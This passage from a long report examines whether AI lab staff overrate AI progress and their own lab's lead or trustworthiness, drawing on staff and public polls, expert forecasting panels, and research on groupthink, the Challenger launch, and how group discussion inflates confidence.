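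*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the research, describes how the two polls worked. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults who had signed up for an online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled its own staff, and 1,334 people from all departments responded. Anthropic has more than 3,000 employees, so the response rate was probably below 45 percent, and those who answered may have been the most enthusiastic. At the extreme, if every employee who did not answer doubted that AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the staff figure would fall from 91 percent to about 40, though that is wildly unlikely.

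Unlike staff, who could only skip a question, adults could answer that they didn't know. Between 12 and 21 percent did so, depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Counting the undecided adults as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's figure to between 31 and 34 percent and widen the gap.

Staff and the public had similar views of what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers conclude that the two groups probably share an understanding of how the labor market works but differ in their experience of AI. This fits the view that insiders reason normally from unusual evidence.

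But Anthropic's staff and the public agree about today's AI, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of that view. Staff often try unreleased models, so if secret capabilities were the source of their confidence, they should rate AI's present abilities higher than the public does. Staff may have considered only released models when they answered, or the public may overrate the models it has. If neither is true, the disagreement is mainly about how fast AI will improve, and staff base their view on the progress they have experienced.

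Insiders have lived through a steep rise in AI use. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI. People who have watched this change have evidence that most Americans lack, though it comes from a company that was unusually eager to adopt AI.

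Public opinion has since moved closer to the staff's view. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, the share who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44 percent.

### What outside experts expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better yardstick than the general public, because most people have no reason to study AI. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the panel to collect regular forecasts from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. Some of the experts work in the AI industry, so the panel isn't made up entirely of outsiders.

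The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while costing no more than five times as much as the human. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

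Those dates leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If AGI does arrive this century, the experts put the chance of it arriving by 2050 at 50 percent and by 2065 at 75 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when this conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Their forecasts therefore imply an even chance of AGI only by the late 2050s.

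The panel and the Anthropic survey asked about different things. AI could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry long before it could outdo good lawyers, therapists and film editors at nearly everything they do. Still, the panel clearly expects slower change than lab leaders do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which describes the panel's first results, notes that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

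The institute asked its panel in the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. The people who follow AI most closely from outside are moving slightly towards the insiders, as the information view predicts, though 74 percent of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

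The panel's results have caused disputes. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks a critic known as titotal for explaining an error in how the institute had framed a question about the panel's future judgment, and thanks the institute for revising its report. Members answering the AGI question must also predict what the panel will think, so their answers reflect expected opinion as well as expected technology. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that another summary made the forecasters sound more bullish about AI than they were.

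### Forecasts that have come due

Mathematics gives the clearest test, because everyone can agree on whether a problem has been solved. In a forecasting tournament the institute held in 2022, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in 2035, while the median expert expected it in 2030. An OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard in the summer of 2025.

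The panel's spring 2026 survey contains the most direct evidence that insiders have an advantage. The institute asked panelists to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress the panel expected in eight months had come in under three weeks, from a model that Anthropic's staff had been using before METR published its result.

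However, not all outsiders expected slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver predicted 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two.

The early evidence favored Silver. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasters with professionals, and *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results by quarter. The AI side trailed by about 11 points in the third quarter of 2024, then by 9, 18 and 20. That trend suggested AI would fall further behind. As late as May 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged that AI was still far behind the professionals. But in Metaculus's comparison for that summer, a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind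 ten professionals, a statistical tie. Cowen, who did not work at a lab, was about right.

Lab leaders are harder to score. They seldom state probabilities, they make a great many predictions, and people tend to repeat the most striking ones. Three with dates attached give mixed results:

- Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights." AI systems did find new mathematical proofs in 2026.
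- Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Across the software industry it was not, although he maintained that autumn that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic.
- Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. It was not.

Amodei's miss is the most instructive because he was far closer to right about his own company than about others. If Anthropic really is a year and a half ahead of the rest of the economy in adopting AI, its staff will see each change early and may assume that others will see it just as soon. An honest observer could make this mistake about the speed of adoption without any pressure from colleagues.

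Ordinary companies have also mispredicted their own AI use. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares American businesses' predictions with their actual use, using Census Bureau surveys from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than the businesses expected, then briefly faster, and lately it has been close to their predictions. Businesses got feedback within months and learned from it, whereas a lab leader who predicts superintelligence gets no such feedback until the date arrives.

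People who expect AGI soon sometimes change their minds, which people defending a creed would be unlikely to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, he and two fellow forecasters moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and then he and one of the others moved them earlier again in 2026.

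So far, insiders have been closer to right about the pace of AI's abilities. Outside forecasters expected success at the Mathematical Olympiad years later than it happened, and by May 2026 AI had nearly reached the level the panel had forecast for software tasks at the end of the year. The insider forecasts that were too early were mainly about when AI would change the rest of the world or surpass people at everything. These forecasts are too few to show that lab staff are well calibrated, and Cowen's success suggests that an outsider with public information could have done as well.

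### Why a good record on pace does not extend to rank

Inside knowledge helps much less in predicting which lab will lead. Staff see their own unreleased models but not their rivals', which can mislead them. Suppose three labs are level, and each has an internal model six months ahead of the one it sells. Staff who compare their internal model with their rivals' products will conclude that they are six months ahead. Staff at all three labs will then overplace their own lab, even if nobody has suppressed any doubts. A careful employee would allow for the rivals' hidden models, but would have to guess how good they are.

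McCrory's year and a half is a lead over the economy in using AI, not a lead over OpenAI or Google in building it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic's lead in building AI will probably be less than a month. In CA23's reading, Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. If the staff are right that such AI is close but overestimate their lead, that pause will last only a few weeks.

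The record on pace is even weaker evidence about trustworthiness. Employees know things about their own lab's care and honesty that outsiders cannot see, but they know much less about rival labs, and the belief that their own lab is the safest depends on both. Outsiders can make some of this comparison. CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, still thinks its models are obviously better aligned in everyday use than OpenAI's. But no lab's staff have any experience of how a company's leaders behave with a decisive lead.

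## The case that groupthink is the wrong explanation

A lab's staff could overrate its rank or its trustworthiness for reasons unrelated to groupthink. Psychologists have been testing Janis's model since the 1970s, and most tests have not supported the role he gave to cohesion, the condition he thought most important. Historians and sociologists have also found other explanations for the disasters that made the idea famous. If these critics are right, a close-knit staff is not good evidence that a lab is overrating itself.

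### Tests on historical decisions

Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, compared ten decisions: the seven that Janis had analyzed and three more he had suggested as possible examples. They recorded how books and articles described the group behind each decision by sorting a set of statements from most to least characteristic. They then compared the resulting patterns with ideal patterns for groupthink, careful deliberation and other kinds of bad decision-making.

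Much of the result supported Janis. According to Esser, the patterns confirmed Janis's classification of all seven cases, five as groupthink and two as careful decision-making. The British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany also fit the groupthink pattern. The failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran did not, although an earlier, looser study had found all eight symptoms of groupthink in it.

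Janis's model did worse when Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues estimated the strength of each link in his chain. Structural and procedural faults, such as insulation and a leader who promotes one option, were strongly linked to concurrence-seeking. Concurrence-seeking was strongly linked to the symptoms of groupthink, and the symptoms to defective decisions. But cohesion and a provocative situation were only weakly linked to concurrence-seeking, and the researchers suggested a simpler model that left out both.

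Ten cases is a small sample for an analysis with this many links. The historians who described the groups also knew how each decision had turned out, and a historian who knows that an invasion failed may notice silences that would have seemed unimportant if it had succeeded.

The psychologist Clark McCauley found the same problem with cohesion in 1989. He split the Cuban missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's advisers first agreed quickly on a tough military response, which McCauley counted as groupthink. They then carefully considered what form it should take and chose a naval blockade. With Janis's other cases, that made eight decisions, six of them groupthink. All eight groups were cohesive, so cohesion could not explain why two avoided groupthink. The best predictors were insulation, promotional leadership and similarity of members. McCauley's reading also weakens Janis's comparison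 of the missile crisis with the Bay of Pigs, because the group Janis admired began with the same kind of mistake.

The number of antecedents does not reliably predict groupthink either. Of the eight antecedents on McCauley's list, the commanders at Pearl Harbor had three and fell into groupthink, while Kennedy's advisers had five when they chose the blockade and avoided it. Turner and Pratkanis knew of no published study showing that groupthink requires all the antecedents, or that it gets worse as more of them are present.

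The two antecedents of groupthink with the best public evidence at Anthropic were outside threat and a leader who promotes one view. If Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues are right, we can learn little from the threat, and the important question is how Amodei runs the meetings where the company makes decisions.

### A theory built from failures

Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, object to how Janis developed the groupthink model. He based it mainly on a few disasters in American foreign policy, and others then applied it to groups of every kind. Aldag and Fuller compare it with Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a theory of motivation based mainly on clinical studies of neurotic people. Like groupthink, Maslow's theory was popular but gained little support from later research.

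Suppose group members hold back doubts in 80 percent of important decisions, good and bad. Someone who studies only fiascoes will find self-censorship in most of them and may conclude that it caused the failures. Janis included two successes for comparison, but he chose those too, and he knew how every case had ended before he looked for symptoms.

Janis and two colleagues avoided some of this problem in 1987. They scored the quality of decision-making in 19 international crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973, and scored the outcomes separately. Crises with more of the seven decision-making defects tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict. This is good evidence that careless procedure leads to bad results, but it doesn't show that a wish to agree caused the carelessness. Haste, ignorance or an overbearing president could also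 have caused it.

### Experiments with leaders and friends

An experimenter can create the antecedents of groupthink instead of searching for them afterwards. Matie Flowers did this in 1977 with 40 small groups of students, who played school administrators dealing with an aging teacher who could no longer keep order. Some groups were made up of friends and others of strangers. Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to encourage discussion. Groups with leaders who encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, while friendship among members made no difference.

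Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies. In most of those that examined leadership, groups with directive leaders shared less information, considered fewer solutions or reported more self-censorship. One study found that leaders who promoted a solution discouraged dissent, but that their groups considered more alternatives. The results for cohesion were weak or contradictory, and in three studies members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than others did.

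Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment was one of those three. When leaders stated a preference early, her groups tended to adopt it, but members privately agreed with their group's choice less than members of groups with more open leaders did. Janis thought people in a cohesive group come to believe what the group wants. Leana's students merely went along, and McCauley concluded that Kennedy's advisers had done the same when they discussed the Bay of Pigs invasion. The difference matters in an AI lab because a confidential survey could find doubts that staff are hiding, but not doubts they have talked themselves out of.

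Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Their data suggested that cohesion may do harm in larger groups whose members are bound by liking one another, but showed no sign of this in groups bound by commitment to the task or pride in the group. An AI lab is supposed to be united by its mission, which is closer to commitment to a task, so stories about "cultish" devotion are less worrying on this evidence. But findings about students committed to a short exercise may not apply to people who think they are protecting humanity.

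The best experimental support for Janis comes from work that Turner, Pratkanis and two colleagues published in 1992. They gave some groups a shared label and had the members discuss their similarities. They also told some groups that if they did badly, a video of their discussion would be shown in training classes. Groups with both the shared identity and the threat made poor decisions. In a later experiment, such groups did better if they had an excuse for failing, which suggests that groups without one had been protecting their self-image. However, groups with neither the shared identity nor the threat also made poor decisions, which Janis's model does not explain.

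The groupthink model did much worse in its broadest test. In 2000 Won-Woo Park gave 64 groups of four students a 50-minute role-playing exercise and tried to measure every variable in the model. *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?* (Aldag, 2022) reports that only two of 23 predictions held up, while seven results were statistically significant in the opposite direction. If the variables were unrelated, about one of the 23 tests would reach the usual standard of significance by chance, so two successes are little better than chance. It is hard to explain the seven reversals the same way.

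Believers in groupthink can fairly say that these experiments leave out the conditions Janis wrote about. A typical one puts students who barely know each other in a room for 20 to 40 minutes with nothing at stake, while Janis was writing about grave decisions under severe stress. The symptoms are also hard to measure. A commercial questionnaire has five questions for each of the eight symptoms, and answers to questions about the same symptom should rise and fall together. Their consistency ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. With measurements this poor, an experiment could easily miss a real effect.

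Psychologists have done little since to settle the matter. Aldag wrote in 2022 that the shortage of research had become more obvious, and his main example was still Park's 2000 experiment. Nobody has run a controlled test of Janis's full model on people building frontier AI. The existing evidence gives much more reason to worry about leaders and procedures than about friendship and loyalty.

### Political calculation at the Bay of Pigs

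By 1998 historians had access to declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis had lacked when he wrote about the Bay of Pigs. The organizational psychologist Roderick Kramer reviewed this material and concluded that Janis had overstated the effects of small-group dynamics. In Kramer's account, Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences, especially the damage each might do to his reputation. Kramer thought Lyndon Johnson did the same over Vietnam.

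Kennedy had a lot to lose by canceling the invasion. During the 1960 campaign he had criticized the Eisenhower administration for being passive towards Cuba. If he stopped an operation that Eisenhower's officials had begun, he would look weak, and the disbanded exiles would tell everyone what he had done, which Allen Dulles called the "disposal problem."

Kramer's reading explains Kennedy's switch to a quieter landing site better than Janis's does. The switch made the invasion easier to deny but harder to win. A president worried mainly about politics might well accept that tradeoff, whereas a group lulled by its own agreement would have had no particular reason to change the plan.

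But political calculation doesn't explain why Kennedy kept believing that the brigade could escape to the mountains, or why nobody corrected him. Turner and Pratkanis treat Kramer's work as a revision of groupthink theory rather than a rejection, because officials who want to keep power may have their own reasons to seek agreement.

Another historian, Gleijeses (1995), blames a misunderstanding. *Ships in the Night* draws on declassified documents and interviews with people from the CIA, the White House and the State Department. It concludes that the CIA and the White House thought they were speaking the same language when they were speaking "utterly different tongues." Kennedy meant it when he ruled out American troops. Dulles admitted in unpublished notes that the CIA had expected the president to do whatever success required once the fighting began. Each side could then feel confident,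 without any pressure to agree, because it assumed the other would deal with the plan's main weakness and did not ask.

Raven (1998), in *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered*, stays closer to Janis's account. He suggests that Kennedy's advisers and Richard Nixon's both had a "runaway norm," a standard of behavior that kept escalating. Raven had earlier found that Nixon's circle was not close-knit in the ordinary sense. Loyalty to Nixon and a strong wish to belong held its members together.

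### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had tried the night before to stop the launch.

Each booster was built in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Forecasters expected a night well below freezing at the launch site in Florida, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. On the coldest earlier launch, with the joints at 53°F, more soot had blown past the first ring than ever before. Thiokol therefore advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

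Thirty-four people discussed this by telephone from Utah, Florida and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster program at Marshall, attacked the engineers' reasoning. Gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F, so cold did not obviously explain the damage. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

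Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, again argued against launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, then said the managers would have to decide. He told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and the three other managers agreed to recommend launching, without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The NASA officials who had final authority over the launch never heard about the argument.

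The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the two sides had overlooked some of their best evidence by comparing only the flights with damaged rings. All four launches below 65°F had caused damage, while only three of the warmer ones had. A group can make this mistake without anyone suppressing dissent, and the engineers who wanted to stop the launch made it too.

Several researchers have nevertheless described the launch as groupthink. Mason seemed to put pressure on a dissenter, and the managers who did not report the objection acted like Janis's mindguards. But the researchers disagree about which symptoms were present, even though they worked from the same commission report. Moorhead, Ference and Neck found all eight in 1991, while Esser found five in 1995. As Rose notes, Mark Maier looked at two of the symptoms in 2002 and concluded that the case was not groupthink.

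In 1989, Esser and a colleague tried to be more systematic by coding 88 statements in the report. They found twice as many pointing to groupthink as against it, and the balance shifted further towards groupthink in the last day before launch. Aldag and Fuller point out that the study had no comparison group, that none of the statements concerned cohesion, and that the shift may only show people converging on a decision. Any group will probably sound more united as its deadline approaches.

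Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote in his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the lower ones. He observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

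NASA flew the shuttles 135 times before retiring them in 2011, and lost two. The chance of at least two losses would have been about 39 percent if the engineers' figure had been right, and about one in a million if the managers' had been.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government funding, or they may have believed what they said, which would mean an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. An outsider who heard only the managers' public statements could not tell which explanation was right.

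The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had begun her research expecting to find that they had broken them under pressure. Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, although the designers had expected no damage. The engineers studied it, calculated that the ring could survive much worse, and classed the risk as acceptable. When more damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Flight after flight returned safely, and each review made the next one easier to pass. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

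NASA's rules also worked against the engineers on the night before the launch. Its managers expected arguments based on numbers. Boisjoly had photographs of soot and strongly believed that cold made the leak worse, but he could not calculate by how much. The engineers later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch unsafe, the reverse of the usual requirement.

Vaughan's account explains much better than Janis's why competent people lived with a known fault for five years. The 34 people on the telephone conference, from a government agency and its supplier, were hardly a close circle of friends, and they argued openly for hours. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 also supports her account. Foam had fallen from the fuel tank on many flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem before a piece fatally damaged a wing. The pattern was the same as seventeen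 years earlier, although most of the people in charge had changed.

Her account is less convincing about the half hour in Utah. Thiokol's managers knew their most important customer was unhappy, and they overruled their own experts, which looks like the result of ordinary pressure from rank and money.

### Baron's revision

In *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), the American psychologist Robert Baron accepted that research had failed to support Janis's account of what causes groupthink. But he argued that the symptoms are real and far more common than Janis imagined. Self-censorship, an illusion of agreement and contempt for outsiders turn up in everyday groups that face no crisis and have no especially close bonds.

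Baron thought three ordinary conditions were enough to produce the symptoms of groupthink: members identify with the group, can tell what its view is, and doubt their ability to solve the problem alone. He relied on older conformity research, including Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which many people gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines after hearing strangers do so. This would explain the results of the experiments on cohesion, because if groups of strangers already show the symptoms, making them friends won't add much.

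The revision keeps the symptoms of groupthink but makes them less useful as a warning. If they are common in successful groups as well as failing ones, we can't infer much about whether a lab will fail from finding them there. Aldag adds that if groupthink only means relying too much on agreement, psychologists knew about it decades before Janis. Anyone who wants to show that AI labs are unusually prone to groupthink must compare them with other organizations, including the universities and agencies that criticize them.

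The Dutch political scientist Paul 't Hart proposed a different revision, which may suit AI better. Janis described anxious groups that avoid thinking about a likely failure. 't Hart added groups that see a chance of great success and become too optimistic. His example was the Iran–Contra affair, in which officials of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to support rebels in Nicaragua. The officials had no close bonds, but tried to do what they thought Reagan wanted before he asked. 't Hart and his colleagues expected that telling members they would have to answer for a decision would help an anxious group, but not an over-optimistic one.

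### What each explanation predicts for an AI lab

These explanations lead an observer to look for different things.

| Explanation | Source of the lab's confidence | What an observer should find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Janis's original model | Close bonds and a wish to agree under stress | Confidence falls when outsiders join the discussion or the bonds loosen |
| Structural faults alone | A leader who pushes one option, insulation and weak procedures | Large, loosely knit labs are as vulnerable as close ones |
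| Kramer's political reading | The cost to leaders of backing down | Decisions change when retreat becomes cheaper, even if forecasts do not |
| Vaughan's normalization | Routine reviews that accept a little more risk each time | Safety limits loosen in small, documented steps after incidents that did no harm |
| Baron's revision | Ordinary conformity | Similar symptoms among rivals, critics and regulators |
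| Incentives alone | Investors, pay and rivalry | Public claims are much bolder than confidential estimates |

The change in Anthropic's strategy that Zarkesh describes partly fits Vaughan's pattern, because each position was a fairly short step from the one before. But normalization also requires that staff took the lack of disaster so far as evidence that the next step was safe, and Zarkesh's letter does not show that they did. A lab could take the same steps because its leaders had learned something or because a rival had caught up.

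Incentives are the simplest explanation for inflated confidence. Suppose five labs each have a 20 percent chance of leading, and their chief executives know it. If investors fund only companies that sound like winners, each chief executive may claim a 60 percent chance. The claims then add up to 300 percent, although nobody has deceived themselves and no employee has kept quiet. Staff who own shares have a similar reason to sound confident in public, and so do recruiters competing for the same researchers. Boastful statements from AI companies are therefore very weak evidence of groupthink.

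Anonymous estimates would be more informative, especially if the lab rewarded accuracy. If staff privately gave their lab a 20 percent chance, incentives would explain the public claim, whereas a private estimate of 60 percent would mean they believed it. Even then, groupthink might not be the cause, because people find it easier to hold beliefs they stand to gain from. Zarkesh's admission of his own motivated reasoning is hard to explain as a sales pitch.

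A lab can also race when its leaders judge their chances accurately. In the earlier example of two programs and a prize worth 100, racing was worth 5 to a program with an even chance of winning, and an even split was worth about 7.07. Suppose the program's leader has promised investors or voters a victory, and backing down would lose the program 30 of its 50 in money and reputation. The split is then worth √20, or about 4.47, which is less than 5, so the leader should race.

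Inviting critics to the meeting would not change that choice, because the leader's estimate is already correct. A joint announcement that let both sides present the agreement as a success might change it, because it would make it easier to back down.

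## Does group discussion raise confidence more than accuracy?

A leader who judges the odds correctly may still race because backing down would be worse. According to the groupthink view, talking with colleagues can also make the odds look better than they are. Psychologists can test this by measuring how sure people are with and without discussion and checking whether they were right.

Even a modest effect could matter. In the earlier example of two programs and a prize worth 100, leaders race when their estimate exceeds about 71 percent. A discussion that raised their estimate from 65 to 75 percent would make them race.

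### Confidence in close-knit groups

Two experiments on Janis's model measured confidence as well as the quality of decisions. Callaway and Esser (1984) told some groups that their members were likely to be compatible and told others that they were not. They also instructed some groups to consider the alternatives fully. Neither step affected how confident members were in their solution. When the researchers re-sorted the groups by how cohesive members felt, cohesive groups without the instructions tended to make the worst decisions, and the groups that showed groupthink disagreed little and were very confident. But people may feel close because a discussion went smoothly, and a smooth discussion would probably also make them more confident.

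In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues asked 60 groups of three students to advise a factory where an aging worker was holding up an assembly line. Members of groups with a shared label rated their confidence at 5.86 out of 7, against 5.46 in the other groups, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference in perceived risk was much clearer, with members of labeled groups rating the riskiness of their solution at 2.20 and the others at 3.02.

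The labeled groups felt safer, but their solutions were no better. Averaged over groups with and without the threat of an embarrassing video, their solutions scored about 2.9 out of 7 for quality, compared with about 3.1 for the other groups. Members of the labeled groups also said they were more comfortable raising objections than members of the other groups. A lab whose staff argue freely could therefore still underrate its risks.

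### Why talking makes people surer

Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, had people predict sports results, talk with others and then make a final prediction alone. The conversations made people more confident, but did not make their predictions more accurate or better calibrated. In other tests, people who found that everyone else disagreed with them often didn't change their minds or become less sure.

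The researchers think this happens because discussion makes people justify their choices, and people convince themselves as they do so. In a third study, people became more confident after working alone to make a case for their position. If this explanation is right, a chief executive who writes long memos defending the company's strategy may become surer of it even if nobody replies.

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) found that people's confidence in an answer depends on how widely it is shared, not on whether it is correct. Koriat paired participants who never met and took the more confident partner's answer to each question. The chosen answers were more accurate than the better partner's on questions that most people get right, but less accurate than the worse partner's on questions that most people get wrong.

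When Koriat (2015) let real pairs talk, discussion strengthened both effects. For example, many people wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and two of them who discuss it will probably end up more certain. Discussion in an AI lab may likewise strengthen whatever most of the staff already think. This may have helped them judge the pace of AI, where insiders have so far been closer to right, but it will make their judgment worse if most of them are wrong about their lab's rank or trustworthiness.

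Collaborators can also become too confident to learn from others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes an experiment in which pairs started with better estimates than individuals. Everyone could then revise their estimates after seeing other people's answers, and the pairs' advantage disappeared. The pairs would have been significantly more accurate if they had deferred to the outside estimates.

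Overconfidence can also pass from one person to another. In *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence* (2021), Joey Cheng and colleagues found that people randomly assigned to work together became more alike in how much they overrated their own ranking, an error called overplacement. Seeing an overconfident peer made people more overconfident, and the effect lasted for days and carried over to different tasks. Overplacement is the error that matters most when a lab judges its chances against a rival.

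### Planning a project together

Leading a lab involves estimating how long one's own work will take, which is a closer comparison than predicting sports results. Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005), in *Collaborative planning and prediction*, asked people to predict when they would finish group projects, from short laboratory tasks to large real ones, and recorded when they finished. Individuals were too optimistic, and groups that discussed the prediction were even more so. Discussion made people focus more on the steps that would lead to success and less on what might go wrong.

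Group discussion could make a lab overrate its rank without making its staff underestimate a rival. Suppose two labs each need 12 months to build a certain system. Each lab's staff discuss their own plan in detail and conclude that they will finish in nine. They don't have a detailed plan for the rival, so they estimate its time from past projects and correctly say 12. Each lab therefore believes it is three months ahead of the other.

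Messervey (2002), in *The planning fallacy and group predictions*, told participants how long a puzzle had taken others and offered them money to finish quickly. In that study and another, half the participants also wrote down a private prediction before any discussion. Even with the information or the private predictions, participants still tended to underestimate the time, and discussion still made their predictions more optimistic. The money may have offset some of the benefit of the information, since people who want to finish quickly tend to predict that they will. According to the British Psychological Society, Buehler and colleagues suggest that combining individual forecasts without discussion may work better.

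But professionals with different expertise can correct one another. Moløkken and Jørgensen (2003), in *Software Effort Estimation*, asked 20 software professionals to estimate the work a project would need, first alone and then in five groups of four. The groups' estimates were less optimistic than the individuals' and closer to the effort the real project had taken. One likely reason is that the groups thought of more of the tasks involved. Discussing what a project requires seems to have helped these professionals by changing what they noticed, which is also why discussing how to succeed misled Buehler's participants.

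### When a group moves further the way it leaned

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 Colorado citizens to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. This is group polarization, and it also affects attitudes to risk. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions*, which covers 33 articles, found that groups tend to take more risk than individuals.

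An opinion can become more extreme without becoming less accurate. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example of three people choosing between options A and B. Seven facts favor A and four equally good ones favor B. Each person knows all four facts for B but only five of the seven for A, so each leans slightly towards A. If they tell one another everything, all three will know seven facts for A and four for B, and they will rightly prefer A more strongly.

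If all three had started with the same five facts, the discussion would have given them no reason to be more confident. Members often struggle to tell new evidence from repetition, because five colleagues who have read the same memo can each put its argument in their own words. A lab's staff should gain much more confidence from a colleague's report of a new experiment than from hearing a colleague repeat the case for the company's strategy.

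The Colorado groups were also politically alike by design. The political scientist James Fishkin runs discussions among people with varied views, who receive briefing materials that set out competing arguments. At one event, Colorado Politics (2026) reports, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 percent to 40. Sunstein (2000) acknowledges that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize and attributes this to their unusual setting. Neither set of discussions measured accuracy, because questions such as affirmative action are largely about values. But they do show that the direction a group moves depends heavily on who attends and what they read beforehand.

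### Facts that only one person knows

Sharing information should be a group's main advantage. Stasser and Titus tested whether groups do it by asking groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight attractive qualities, B and C had four each, and each of the three also had four unattractive ones.

Some students read everything about all three candidates, while others read only a part, chosen to mislead them. In one version, each member of a four-person group learned two of candidate A's eight good points and all four of A's bad ones. Each also learned all four of candidate B's good points but only one of B's bad ones. Together, the four members had every fact. The researchers warned all the students that their colleagues might know things they did not.

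Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83 percent chose A, the best candidate, compared with 18 percent of the 38 groups whose members each had part of the information. In the version that favored B, 61 percent of the students preferred B before the discussion and 75 percent afterwards. They also remembered more of the winner's good points after talking, though most of them had already read those points. The few groups that chose A all included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

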